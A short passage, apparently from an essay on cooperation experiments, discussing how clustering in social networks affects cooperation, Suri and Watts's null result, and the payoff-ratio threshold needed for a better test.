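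Experimenters cannot switch off people's memory, but they can hide neighbours' actions and all payoffs until the end of a session. Suri and Watts found no difference between graphs and isolated groups, but Rand and colleagues calculated that the payoffs were equivalent to a b/c below the number of neighbours, k, where clustering should make no difference either. Repeating Suri and Watts's comparison with b/c well above k would better test whether clustering has an effect. With five neighbours and 24 players, the exact threshold for b/c is 7.9, so the experiment would need a ratio of perhaps 12, or larger groups of subjects.
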